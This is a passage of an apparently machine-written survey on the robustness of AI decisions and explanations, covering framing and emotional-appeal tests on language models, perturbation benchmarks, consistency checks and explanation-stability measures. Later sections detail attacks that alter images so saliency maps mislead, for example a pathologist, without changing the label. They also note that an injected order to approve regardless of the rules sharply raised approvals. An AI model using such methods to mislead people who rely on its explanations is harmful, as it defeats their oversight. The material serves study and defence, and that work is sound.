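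Instructing the model to reason from the underlying probabilities reduced the change rate from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about the rate when the same prompt is repeated. Stating both makes the two prompts nearly alike, so it removes the difference in framing rather than teaching the model to ignore it. This is good enough for an operator who controls the form, but it is harder to arrange when users describe the odds in their own words.

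Emotional appeals had far less effect in an experiment with explicit rules. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models nine cases involving loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the model should refuse the application. One version adds a vivid story of hardship and another adds a neutral passage of about the same length, but neither changes the score. A third version tests whether the model responds to evidence at all by raising the score to 700, which should change the decision. Across the nine cases, the models passed that test 82% of the time.

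Favourable decisions were 0.1 percentage points less common with the emotional story than with the neutral passage, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4 points. Chun and Elkins report this as a Cohen's h of 0.003. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Cohen's h is about 0.30 when approvals rise from 50% to 65%, and 0.003 when they rise from 50% to 50.15%. Earlier studies of people found framing effects between 0.3 and 0.8, but nobody has tested people on these nine cases, so the comparison is rough.

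Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so h can be near zero even when individual decisions change. If a story turns 20 denials into approvals and 20 approvals into denials, h is 0. Here the flip rate was also low. Only 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs flipped, split almost evenly between the two directions. Chun and Elkins attribute these flips to randomness in the models' output.

A smaller pilot with stories designed to be more persuasive gave less clear results. The net shift was only 0.6 points, but the reported flip rate was 43%. The answers may have been paired incorrectly. Three of the nine cases call for a favourable decision, so randomly pairing correct answers from different cases would produce disagreement about 44% of the time. Until the flip rate is explained, the main experiment is better evidence.

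The main result also held when Chun and Elkins removed the rule against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. The shift was 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. However, a direct order to approve regardless of the rules raised approvals from 33.8% to 84.8%. The models therefore resisted one kind of irrelevant text but were not hard to manipulate in general.

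### Typos, padding and other surface changes

The paradox in Chun and Elkins's title is that models can be unaffected by a moving story yet make mistakes because of how a question is laid out. They take the claim about layout from earlier work and do not measure it on their own cases. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in widely used tests without changing the right answers, then tested eight models on them.

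The table gives the loss of accuracy from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the question. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
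| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A drop in accuracy understates inconsistency, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong, and a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves accuracy unchanged. The changes also affected some models more than others. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) in 63% of cases. Someone who uses such a ranking to choose a system may therefore be relying partly on how the test was punctuated.

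Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of question difficulty from the effect of wording. They calculate the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between versions of the same question, and call it brittleness. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in only two of the four. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the variance over all eight answers is 0.1875. The difference between the questions' averages (1 and 0.5) accounts for 0.0625 of this, and differences between versions of the same question account for the other 0.125, so brittleness is two thirds. Brittleness was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include ordinary variation between runs and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

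Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more consistent. The average loss from three word-level changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Measuring how much disturbance a model tolerates requires tests at several levels of severity. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expands 100 grade-school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests. Most of these apply changes such as paraphrases, typing errors or irrelevant context, each at up to five levels of severity. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems, so a model that starts at 90% collapses when it falls below 72%. The paper also defines a stability score, which is the accuracy of the model's answers, with more weight on problems whose text changed more, and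 does not cover the stability of explanations.

The stronger of the four models she tested coped well with surface changes. This is consistent with Brittlebench, since a loss of six or nine points would not count as a collapse. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, such as an added order to ignore the problem. All four also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

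One possible reason a model could resist emotional appeals yet be sensitive to formatting is that the cases differ in how clear-cut they are. A credit score of 672 is below 680, so an irrelevant influence would have to be strong to change the decision. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found most of their flips in ambiguous dilemmas, where a weak influence is enough. When Chun and Elkins tried a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress," the emotional story shifted decisions by 8.2 points, though the interval included zero.

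The two kinds of change may also affect different stages of the model's work. A hardship story is written in readable sentences, so the model can recognise it as a personal appeal and set it aside under the rules, as developers train models to do. Formatting alters the text that the model uses to work out the question. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar chunks. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out, two accounts of the same facts can also resemble very different parts of a model's training data. A model may therefore handle one account better than the other even if neither contains anything that a rule could tell it to ignore.

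This explanation is plausible but untested. Brittlebench offers some support, since added context reduced both commercial models' performance less than word-level changes did on the same questions. However, the added context was not purely emotional. A proper test would apply both kinds of change to the same rule-bound cases and report the flip rate for each.

### Questions whose answers must fit together

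In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr introduced logical checks as a general way to test systems that may be better than people at their task. People can't reliably judge the evaluations of a chess program that beats every human player, but they can see that equivalent positions should get the same evaluation. The researchers found that a strong chess program gave opposite evaluations to some equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 forecast a sports record would get worse and then better, although a record can't get worse. In a test on legal decisions, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

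These checks suit forecasts because the right answer does not exist until later. One rule is that the probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of not passing, for a total of 115%. By its own figures, the forecaster should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes, and 55p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. A trader who sells it both tickets collects £1.15, pays out £1 whatever happens, and keeps 15p.

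Paleka and colleagues turned this guaranteed profit into a general measure of inconsistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), and found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. A single rule is easy to satisfy without skill. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the test above, but it fails when asked about each of three candidates for a post that only one can win, because its answers add up to 150%.

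Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, measured violations of the same rule in three small models. They used Jev, a way of querying language models that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of free text. They asked each model whether a passage contained invented content and, in a separate query, whether it was factual. For the forecaster above, the gap between the two answers is 0.60 − (1 − 0.55) = 0.15, which is also the total variation distance between them. In the study, the average gap was 0.19 for the smallest model, 0.14 for the middle one and 0.09 for the largest.

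The model's wrong decisions tended to have larger gaps than its right ones. When one wrongly decided case was compared with one rightly decided case, the wrong one had the larger gap about 91% of the time. This is partly because a large gap often puts the two answers on opposite sides of 0.5, so one of them must be wrong. The gap is still useful because an operator can compute it for a new case before anyone knows the right answer, and send the cases with the largest gaps to a person.

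Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of having a model classify a question as answerable or not, either by asking it directly or by including "unable to answer" among the options. The two methods gave conflicting results in 37% of cases for the smallest model and 17% for the largest. An operator who relies on a model to hand over the cases it cannot decide may therefore get quite different cases depending on which method the operator uses.

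## Explanation stability: how it is measured and what it leaves out

A lender refuses two applicants whose records are almost identical. It tells one that the main reason was her debt and the other that it was his savings. The decisions are consistent, but the explanations are unstable, and both applicants have grounds to doubt them. To measure explanation stability, a tester has to decide how to compare two explanations, which inputs count as similar, and how hard to search for similar inputs with different explanations.

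### How far an explanation moves

Suppose a lender gets ratings of each applicant from two credit agencies and uses the higher one as the score, so f = max(x₁, x₂). One applicant has ratings of 1.00 and 0.99, and another has 0.99 and 1.00, so both score 1.00. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 1) for the second, because a tiny change in an applicant's lower rating would not affect the score.

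Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the distance between two explanations by the distance between the inputs. If e(x) is the explanation for input x, their local Lipschitz ratio is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x′ ranges over the inputs within a chosen radius of x, and the bars denote straight-line length. The two applicants' explanations are √2 apart and their ratings are 0.01 × √2 apart, so the ratio for this pair is 100. The maximum for the first applicant is about 200, because the nearest inputs at which the second agency takes over are only half as far away as the other applicant. For someone with ratings of 1.0000 and 0.9999 it is about 20,000. No single limit holds for every applicant.

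Maximum sensitivity is the largest distance between e(x) and e(x′) within the radius, without the division. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) credit this measure to Yeh and colleagues. Here it is √2 (about 1.41) for any radius that reaches the switch, because the rule has only two gradients.

Other measures compare only the order of the features. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. Rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's version is the share of feature pairs that the two explanations put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two explanations rank four features identically except that the top two are swapped, five of the six pairs agree and the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The top-1 overlap is 0% and the top-2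 overlap is 100%.

The measure can matter as much as the explanation method. The table compares three methods on the two applicants. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. The baseline is a rating of 0 from each agency, and SHAP also uses 0 for a rating it has not yet revealed.

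| Method | First applicant | Second applicant | Distance moved | Ratio for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 1.41 | 100 |
| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 | 1 |

SHAP's attributions change little because SHAP averages over both orders of revealing the ratings. The first applicant's rating of 1.00 adds 1.00 if it is revealed first but only 0.01 if it is revealed second, and the average is 0.505. Yet the top-1 overlap is 0 and the rank correlation is −1 for all three methods, so a tester who looked only at rankings would call SHAP as unstable as the gradient. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also warns that ranking measures can penalise changes in attributions unfairly.

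### Allowing for changes in the model

The Lipschitz ratio compares the change in an explanation only with the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a model may process two nearby inputs quite differently even when it puts them in the same class. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and altered some of the points slightly. The network classified the altered points as before, but its intermediate values for some of them resembled those for points in the other class. They argue that an accurate explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes.

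Three proposed ratios measure stability by dividing the proportional change in the explanation by a change elsewhere. Relative input stability divides it by the proportional change in the input, relative representation stability by the proportional change in the network's intermediate values, and relative output stability by the change in the raw scores from which the network picks a class. Each measure takes the maximum ratio over small perturbations that leave the class unchanged. Despite the names, a high value means an unstable explanation.

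Suppose a perturbation changes the input by 5%, the intermediate values by 40% and the explanation by 50%. The explanation's change is 10 times the input's change but only 1.25 times the change in the intermediate values. The second ratio suggests that the explanation changed because the network's intermediate values did. It does not show that the explanation changed in the right direction, and almost any explanation would seem stable by this measure if the network's intermediate values were erratic.

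Agarwal and colleagues compute the proportional change feature by feature, which is undefined when an attribution is 0, as in the example of the two credit ratings. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) divides by the overall length of the explanation instead, which gives a relative input stability of about 141. The output did not change, so relative output stability would divide by zero without the small floor its formula sets on the denominator. The result therefore depends on the floor the tester chooses. It is about 1,414 with a floor of 0.001 and about 14 with a floor of 0.1.

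Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods, and random numbers as a control, on records about credit, bail and income. They perturbed 100 cases from each dataset 50 times each. None of the methods was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%. The researchers also proved that relative input stability cannot exceed relative representation stability times a constant, which depends on how sharply the network's intermediate values respond to the input. This limit was on average 233% above the measured value, so it is a loose guide to an explanation's stability.

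### A hierarchy of requirements

A tester can turn any of these measures into a requirement that a system either meets or fails. Noppel and Wressnegger build such requirements from a restriction, which selects the pairs of inputs to compare, and a constraint, which limits how far the two explanations may differ. The restriction may require the inputs to lie within a distance δ of each other, to belong to the same class, or both, or it may be omitted. The Lipschitz constraint allows a difference of at most K times the distance between the inputs, similarity allows at most ε, and equality allows none. Noppel and Wressnegger also let the tester rescale one explanation before comparing the two, so that only the relative sizes of the attributions count.

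If the explanations of inputs within distance δ of each other obey a Lipschitz bound K, they differ by at most Kδ, so they also meet the similarity requirement for every ε ≥ Kδ. With K = 5 and δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees similarity for ε = 0.5 but not for ε = 0.3. The lemma in *SoK* reverses this inequality, as ε ≤ Kδ, but its proof and the accompanying diagram are correct.

Similarity does not imply a Lipschitz bound. The gradient of the higher-rating rule never changes by more than 1.41, so it meets the similarity requirement for ε = 1.41 everywhere. But the gradient has no Lipschitz bound, because it can change by that full amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

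If any two nearby inputs must have equal explanations, then two distant inputs connected by a chain of small steps must also have equal explanations. When the input space has no gaps, the whole system can therefore have only one explanation. Comparing only inputs of the same class can break the chain, since approved applicants may form separate groups with refused applicants between them. Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss three combinations as too strict to be relevant: equal explanations for all inputs, similar explanations for all inputs, and a single explanation for each class.

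The hierarchy also distinguishes between requirements that papers have called by the same name. Noppel and Wressnegger cite one paper that used "attributional robustness" to mean a Lipschitz bound, and others that used it to mean that nearby inputs with the same class have similar explanations. A system could meet the second requirement but not the first, as the gradient of the higher-rating rule does when ε is large enough.

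### Random and adversarial tests

The maximum in these formulas covers infinitely many inputs, so testers have to estimate it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. They allowed 200 evaluations for each case, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because these take longer to compute. For categorical data, where tiny changes make little sense, they compared only real cases that lay close together.

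LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. In tests on handwritten digits, every method was vulnerable, LIME most of all. A barely visible change to one photograph of a dog moved the probability of the predicted breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the explanation looked remarkably different. An attacker could also exploit this instability.

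Methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable overall than those that use gradients. Some of this may be sampling noise, because LIME draws its altered copies at random and can give two different explanations of the same input. If the explanations differ by 0.02 and the tester divides by an input distance of 0.001, the ratio is 20 even when the perturbation had no effect. A tester should therefore first repeat the explanation on the unaltered input to measure this noise, just as the repetition rate helps to interpret a flip rate.

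Random perturbations can miss the worst case for explanations, just as they can for decisions. Myana and colleagues tested ERIG, a new variant of integrated gradients, with both random and adversarial perturbations. At each step along the path from the baseline to the image, ERIG divides the change in the network's output among the pixels, giving larger shares to pixels with larger squared gradients. A temperature setting controls how evenly the change is divided.

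The random test applied 50 perturbations to each image, each changing every pixel value by up to 0.1. The adversarial test used gradient ascent to search within the same limit for a perturbation that changed the explanation but not the predicted class. The search ran for 100 steps from each of three starting points. The table gives results for three of the six networks.

| Network and method | Maximum sensitivity, random | Maximum sensitivity, adversarial | Relative input stability, random | Relative input stability, adversarial |
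|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, integrated gradients | 0.687 | 2.040 | 30.3 | 117.3 |
| ResNet101, ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.00013 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet, integrated gradients | 0.346 | 1.270 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| EfficientNet, ERIG | 0.000067 | 0.00090 | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| EVA-02, integrated gradients | 0.656 | 1.166 | 134.2 | 65.5 |
| EVA-02, ERIG | 0.000067 | 0.00023 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

ERIG was the most stable method on every network in both the random test and the adversarial search, but the size of its advantage sometimes changed a lot between the two. On EfficientNet, ERIG's relative input stability was 11 times worse under the adversarial search than in the random test, and its lead over integrated gradients shrank from a factor of about 15 to less than 5. Myana and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ERIG's advantage carries over unchanged.

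Neither the adversarial test nor the random test gives an upper limit on instability. For integrated gradients on EVA-02, the adversarial test gave a relative instability of 65.5, lower than the random test's 134.2, although a true worst case would be at least as high as any value found by chance. The adversarial search aimed to change the angle between the two explanations, not the relative instability ratio, and it kept only three end points for each image. The formulas for the random test also do not require the predicted class to stay the same.

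The scale of the attributions can also affect stability scores. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 cuts maximum sensitivity a thousandfold without changing how the explanation ranks the pixels. Of the three stability measures in the study, only relative input stability corrects for scale. In the random test on ResNet101, ERIG's maximum sensitivity was about 8,000 times lower than that of integrated gradients, but its relative input stability was only 28 times lower. By relative input stability, ERIG was between 1.4 and 13 times more stable than the next-best method in the random test. The average improvement of about 55 times that Myana and colleagues report combines all three measures.

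### Which inputs count as similar

Kiourti and colleagues think these tests partly measure the wrong thing, because when a small perturbation changes the model's output, an unstable explanation may reflect a weakness of the model, not of the explanation method. Adding noise of up to 0.05 to each value of an example image made their classifier mislabel about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it mislabel 85%.

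Output similarity-based robustness is the average distance between the explanation of an input and those of similar inputs. Two inputs count as similar only if they lie close together and the model gives them nearly the same raw score for the predicted class. Because the measure is an average, it does not show how much the explanation could change in the worst case. The similar inputs come from a separate image generator for each image, and training each generator takes from 46 seconds to about 3 minutes.

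For each of three image datasets, they trained one accurate classifier and one poor one. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both classifiers, while the older measures did not. They take this as evidence that their measure assesses the method independently of the model. It is some evidence, but a measure could also keep the same ranking for a bad reason, such as a difference in the scale of the methods' attributions. They also allowed the raw scores to differ widely, so in practice the condition may have required little more than the class staying the same.

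Requiring similar outputs does not ensure that the model reaches them in the same way. The two applicants with swapped ratings have identical scores and nearly identical records, so they count as similar under this definition too, even though each score depends on a different agency. Relative representation stability can in principle detect such a change inside a network, but computing it requires access to the intermediate values.

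Other definitions move further from the usual idea of a small change. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the cosine similarity of SHAP values over pairs of film reviews with the same label. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. A low score may reflect variety in the reviews, because one positive review may praise the acting and another the music, and good explanations of the two should then differ. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that noise in SHAP also affects the score.

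*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition of stability that considers only minor variations in unimportant features. This avoids penalising an explanation for responding to a change that matters. However, the tester must already know which features are unimportant, and people often want an explanation to find that out.

### Stable but empty explanations

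An explainer that returns (0.6, −0.8) for every input is perfectly stable. Its Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity are 0, its top-k overlap is always 100%, and it meets every requirement in Noppel and Wressnegger's hierarchy, including those they consider too strict. It is correct for the original loan score, whose gradient is (0.6, −0.8), but it would be just as stable for a lender with different weights, where it is wrong. An operator could exploit this to hide discrimination by showing every applicant the same harmless explanation.

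Real methods can approach this extreme. As ERIG's temperature rises, it gives the pixels more equal shares, and the explanation approaches a uniform grey image. Myana and colleagues found that their measure of noise kept improving with temperature and stability stayed good, but the explanations became worse at identifying the pixels that mattered. They settled on a temperature of 3 as a compromise, though a developer tuning only for stability and low noise would have had no reason to stop there.

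One way to test whether an explanation depends on the model is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two such tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In the first, the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, either in a single layer or in successive layers until the whole network is randomized. In the second, the tester trains the network on data with shuffled labels, which removes the real relationship between images and labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce a clearly different map in both cases.

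The plain gradient passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the network's internal activity to produce a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation failed. It works backwards through the network as the gradient does, but discards negative values. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes its map as staying similar throughout the randomisation, and the method as essentially an edge detector. A person could see a sharp outline of a bird in such a map and conclude that the network had recognised the bird, even if the network's weights were random. The map would probably also score well for stability, since two nearly identical photographs have nearly identical edges.

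Some results were less clear-cut. According to the textbook, the outline of the bird remained visible when the tester multiplied the gradient by the input. This is unsurprising, since the product includes the picture whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also found that comparing the maps visually sometimes led to a different conclusion from comparing their pixel rankings, so the result can depend on the same choice of measure as in a stability test.

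*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the tests. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared networks trained to recognise one or the other with a random network. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient: it highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. The paper concludes that the original results depend on the images and that these tests give no reason to prefer either method.

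The two findings are compatible. Guided backpropagation can show which of two objects a network uses, yet fail to show on an ordinary photograph whether the network has learned anything. The original failure should matter more to a doctor reading ordinary scans, which may not contain a second object to make the difference visible.

Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, as Sarpong and Commey point out. An explainer could scramble a model's weights into a fixed list of numbers and return that list for every input. This useless explainer would pass the test, because new weights produce a new list, and it would also be perfectly stable across inputs.

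### When an explanation ought to change

The opposite failure is an explanation that stays the same when the model's behaviour changes. Raising the second rating by 0.005 does not change the score of the applicant with ratings of 1.00 and 0.99, but it raises the score of the applicant with 0.99 and 1.00 by 0.005. The gradient's sudden jump correctly describes this difference. The SHAP values of about a half for each agency are more stable, but they do not show that a small improvement in the first applicant's second rating would leave her score unchanged.

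Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether explanations of an unstable model should be stable depends on their purpose. An engineer looking for faults probably wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that affected only a single image. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs the influences that persist across similar inputs. They suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more stable than the model.

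The right explanation also depends on the size of the changes it should describe. Infidelity, another measure that Sarpong and Commey trace to Yeh and colleagues, is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how perturbations change the output. Suppose each of the first applicant's ratings varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.001. The second rating almost never overtakes the first, so predictions from the gradient, (1, 0), have almost no error. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the second rating often overtakes the first. The gradient's infidelity is then about 0.0089, while an explanation of (0.5, 0.5) has an infidelity of about 0.0045.

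Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input gives roughly (0.5, 0.5) when the noise is large. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that more noise makes such an average more stable. According to Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues showed that this kind of smoothing lowers maximum sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase infidelity. Stability and accuracy can therefore improve together if the user cares about changes roughly the size of the noise.

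Kiourti and colleagues found an apparent conflict between stability and fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their tests but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by removing large sets of pixels (half the image, for the digits) and checking whether the attributions predicted the drop in the output. Two methods that did well on this test, integrated gradients and gradient times input, multiply the gradient by the input, whereas SmoothGrad does not. The effect of removing a pixel depends on how bright it was, so the test favours those methods for a reason unrelated to stability, and the result is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

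### What attributions cannot settle

Explanations that are stable across inputs may not be stable across models. Suppose savings and net worth are almost interchangeable in a lender's data. One training run may produce a model that relies on savings, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on net worth. After the lender retrains, a customer may then get a new explanation even though their record and decision have not changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features overlap in this way. A faithful ranking puts savings first for the first model and net worth first for the second, so a complete ranking, which must order the two, cannot stay the same and be faithful to both models.

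The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently. The proposed remedy is to average the attributions over many models and stop ranking features that are nearly interchangeable. A lender could then report that savings and net worth mattered together. That report stays within what the data can distinguish, but it describes a group of models, while the customer's decision came from one of them.

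*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines what a user can infer from attributions about how a model would respond if the input changed. Its main result concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. It is linear, roughly, if each feature gets the attribution it would get if considered alone when the features do not interact.

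Suppose two models score applicants on savings alone, the first by f(x) = x and the second by g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both give 0 when savings are 0 and 1 when savings are 1, so for an applicant with savings of 1, any complete method with a baseline of 0 must give savings an attribution of 1 in both models. If her savings rise to 1.1, the first score rises to 1.1 but the second falls to 0.88. An applicant who knows only that savings contributed 1 cannot tell whether saving more would help. She could not tell from the stability measure either, since the Lipschitz ratio within 0.1 of her savings is 1 for the first model and 1.2 for the second.

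Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for "mildly rich" model classes, which are, loosely, flexible enough to include models that differ in this way near the applicant's case. Without strong extra assumptions about the data or the training procedure, one cannot conclude that the attributions help a user predict such a model's response better than random guessing. They apply this result to advising people how to change a decision and to finding features on which a model wrongly relies. They also show that the methods lead to wrong inferences with significant probability for simpler models that the theorem does not cover.

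The theorem limits what attributions can guarantee, but they can still be useful alongside other information. For example, knowing that a score always rises with savings could rule out the second model. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but its gradient at 1 is only 0.034. The gradient does not account for the rise, but it correctly shows that a small further increase in x would add little. At savings of 1, the gradient is 1 for the first lender's model and −1 for the second's, so it separates two models that a complete attribution cannot. More simply, an applicant who can query the model can enter savings of 1.1 and see how her score changes.

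## Changing the explanation by changing the input

If a system's explanations are unstable, an attacker can alter an input to change the explanation without changing the decision. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced this attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), and medicine was one of their main concerns. Suppose a pathologist uses a classifier to detect malignant tissue, along with a heat map of which part of the image led to the result. If someone has altered the image so that the map highlights a different part, she may take a biopsy from the wrong place. She can't tell from the label that anything is wrong, because the classifier still correctly labels the image malignant.

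### The first attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε and the predicted class staying the same

I(x) is the explanation of image x, and D measures how much two explanations differ. The attributions were stripped of their signs and then rescaled to add up to 1, so an attack could not succeed just by making every attribution larger.

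The search works like the gradient search for a changed decision, but after 300 small steps it keeps the image whose explanation changed most among those that still get the original class. Many image networks are hard to search this way because they consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is made up of flat pieces, and the gradient is constant on each piece, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to move. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this problem by planning the attack on a copy of the network with slightly rounded units, then using the resulting image on the original network.

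"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. Even random changes of 8 steps out of 255 to every pixel value disturbed the explanations. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels would share only about 2% in a 224 by 224 photograph.

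Deliberate attacks of the same size reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation much further. One version lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the centre of the heat map as far as possible. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. A third shifted the map towards a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, and the network still recognised the truck.

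The attack also worked on influence functions, which explain an output by identifying the training examples that affected it most. On 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, it left only two of the five most influential examples in the top five, and the full ranking became essentially uncorrelated with the original. Slightly larger random changes lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation in detail. Their attack searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

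‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, t is the heat map the attacker wants, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the search protects that output. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with each of six explanation methods, each time copying the heat map of another random photograph. The copies closely resembled their targets. No predicted class changed, and the outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. In one demonstration, the new heat map spelled out a message that the explanation was manipulated.

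### An attack without the weights

Both of these attacks need the network's weights, but the single-step attack by Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo needs only the network's predictions and explanations. The attacker finds the network's second most likely class for the original image and picks a photograph that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. The attacker then selects the colour values with the highest attributions in that photograph and mixes a little of each into the same position in the original. With a mixing weight of 0.03, each new value is 97% of the original value plus 3% of the value from the photograph.

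The table gives results for that weight and for an explanation method that combines DeepLIFT with SHAP. ResNet-18 is an older type of image network, and ViT-B16 is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. The change in the explanation is the sum of all changes in the attributions divided by the size of the original explanation, so it can exceed 100%. Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise.

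| Network and share of top values mixed in | Explanation change, attack | Explanation change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 points | 0.14 points |
| ResNet-18, 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18, 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 2.47 | 1.19 |
| ViT-B16, 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B16, 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 | 0.18 |
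| ViT-B16, 80% | 120.5% | 59.0% | 2.25 | 0.54 |

On ResNet-18, the attack did only slightly better than noise when it altered 10% of the values, and worse than noise when it altered 1%. These results are better evidence of unstable explanations than of an effective attack. On ViT-B16, the attack changed the explanation more than twice as much as noise did. Noise affected ViT-B16's confidence less than it affected ResNet-18's, yet the attack changed ViT-B16's explanations far more, so a network with steadier decisions can have less stable explanations. An attacker cannot choose the new explanation, which makes this attack less useful for deception than the one by Dombrowski and colleagues.

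### Why the gradient can turn so quickly

The inputs that share an output form a surface, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient points in the direction in which the output increases fastest, at right angles to the surface. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to move along the surface, and the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends.

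For the lender that uses the higher of two credit ratings, f = max(x₁, x₂), each contour of the score has a sharp corner. The contour for a score of 1.00 runs along x₁ = 1.00 until x₂ reaches 1.00, then turns 90 degrees and runs along x₂ = 1.00. The applicants with ratings of (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are on either side of this corner, so their gradients are at right angles although their scores are the same.

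Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound. If p and q are nearby inputs with the same output, then

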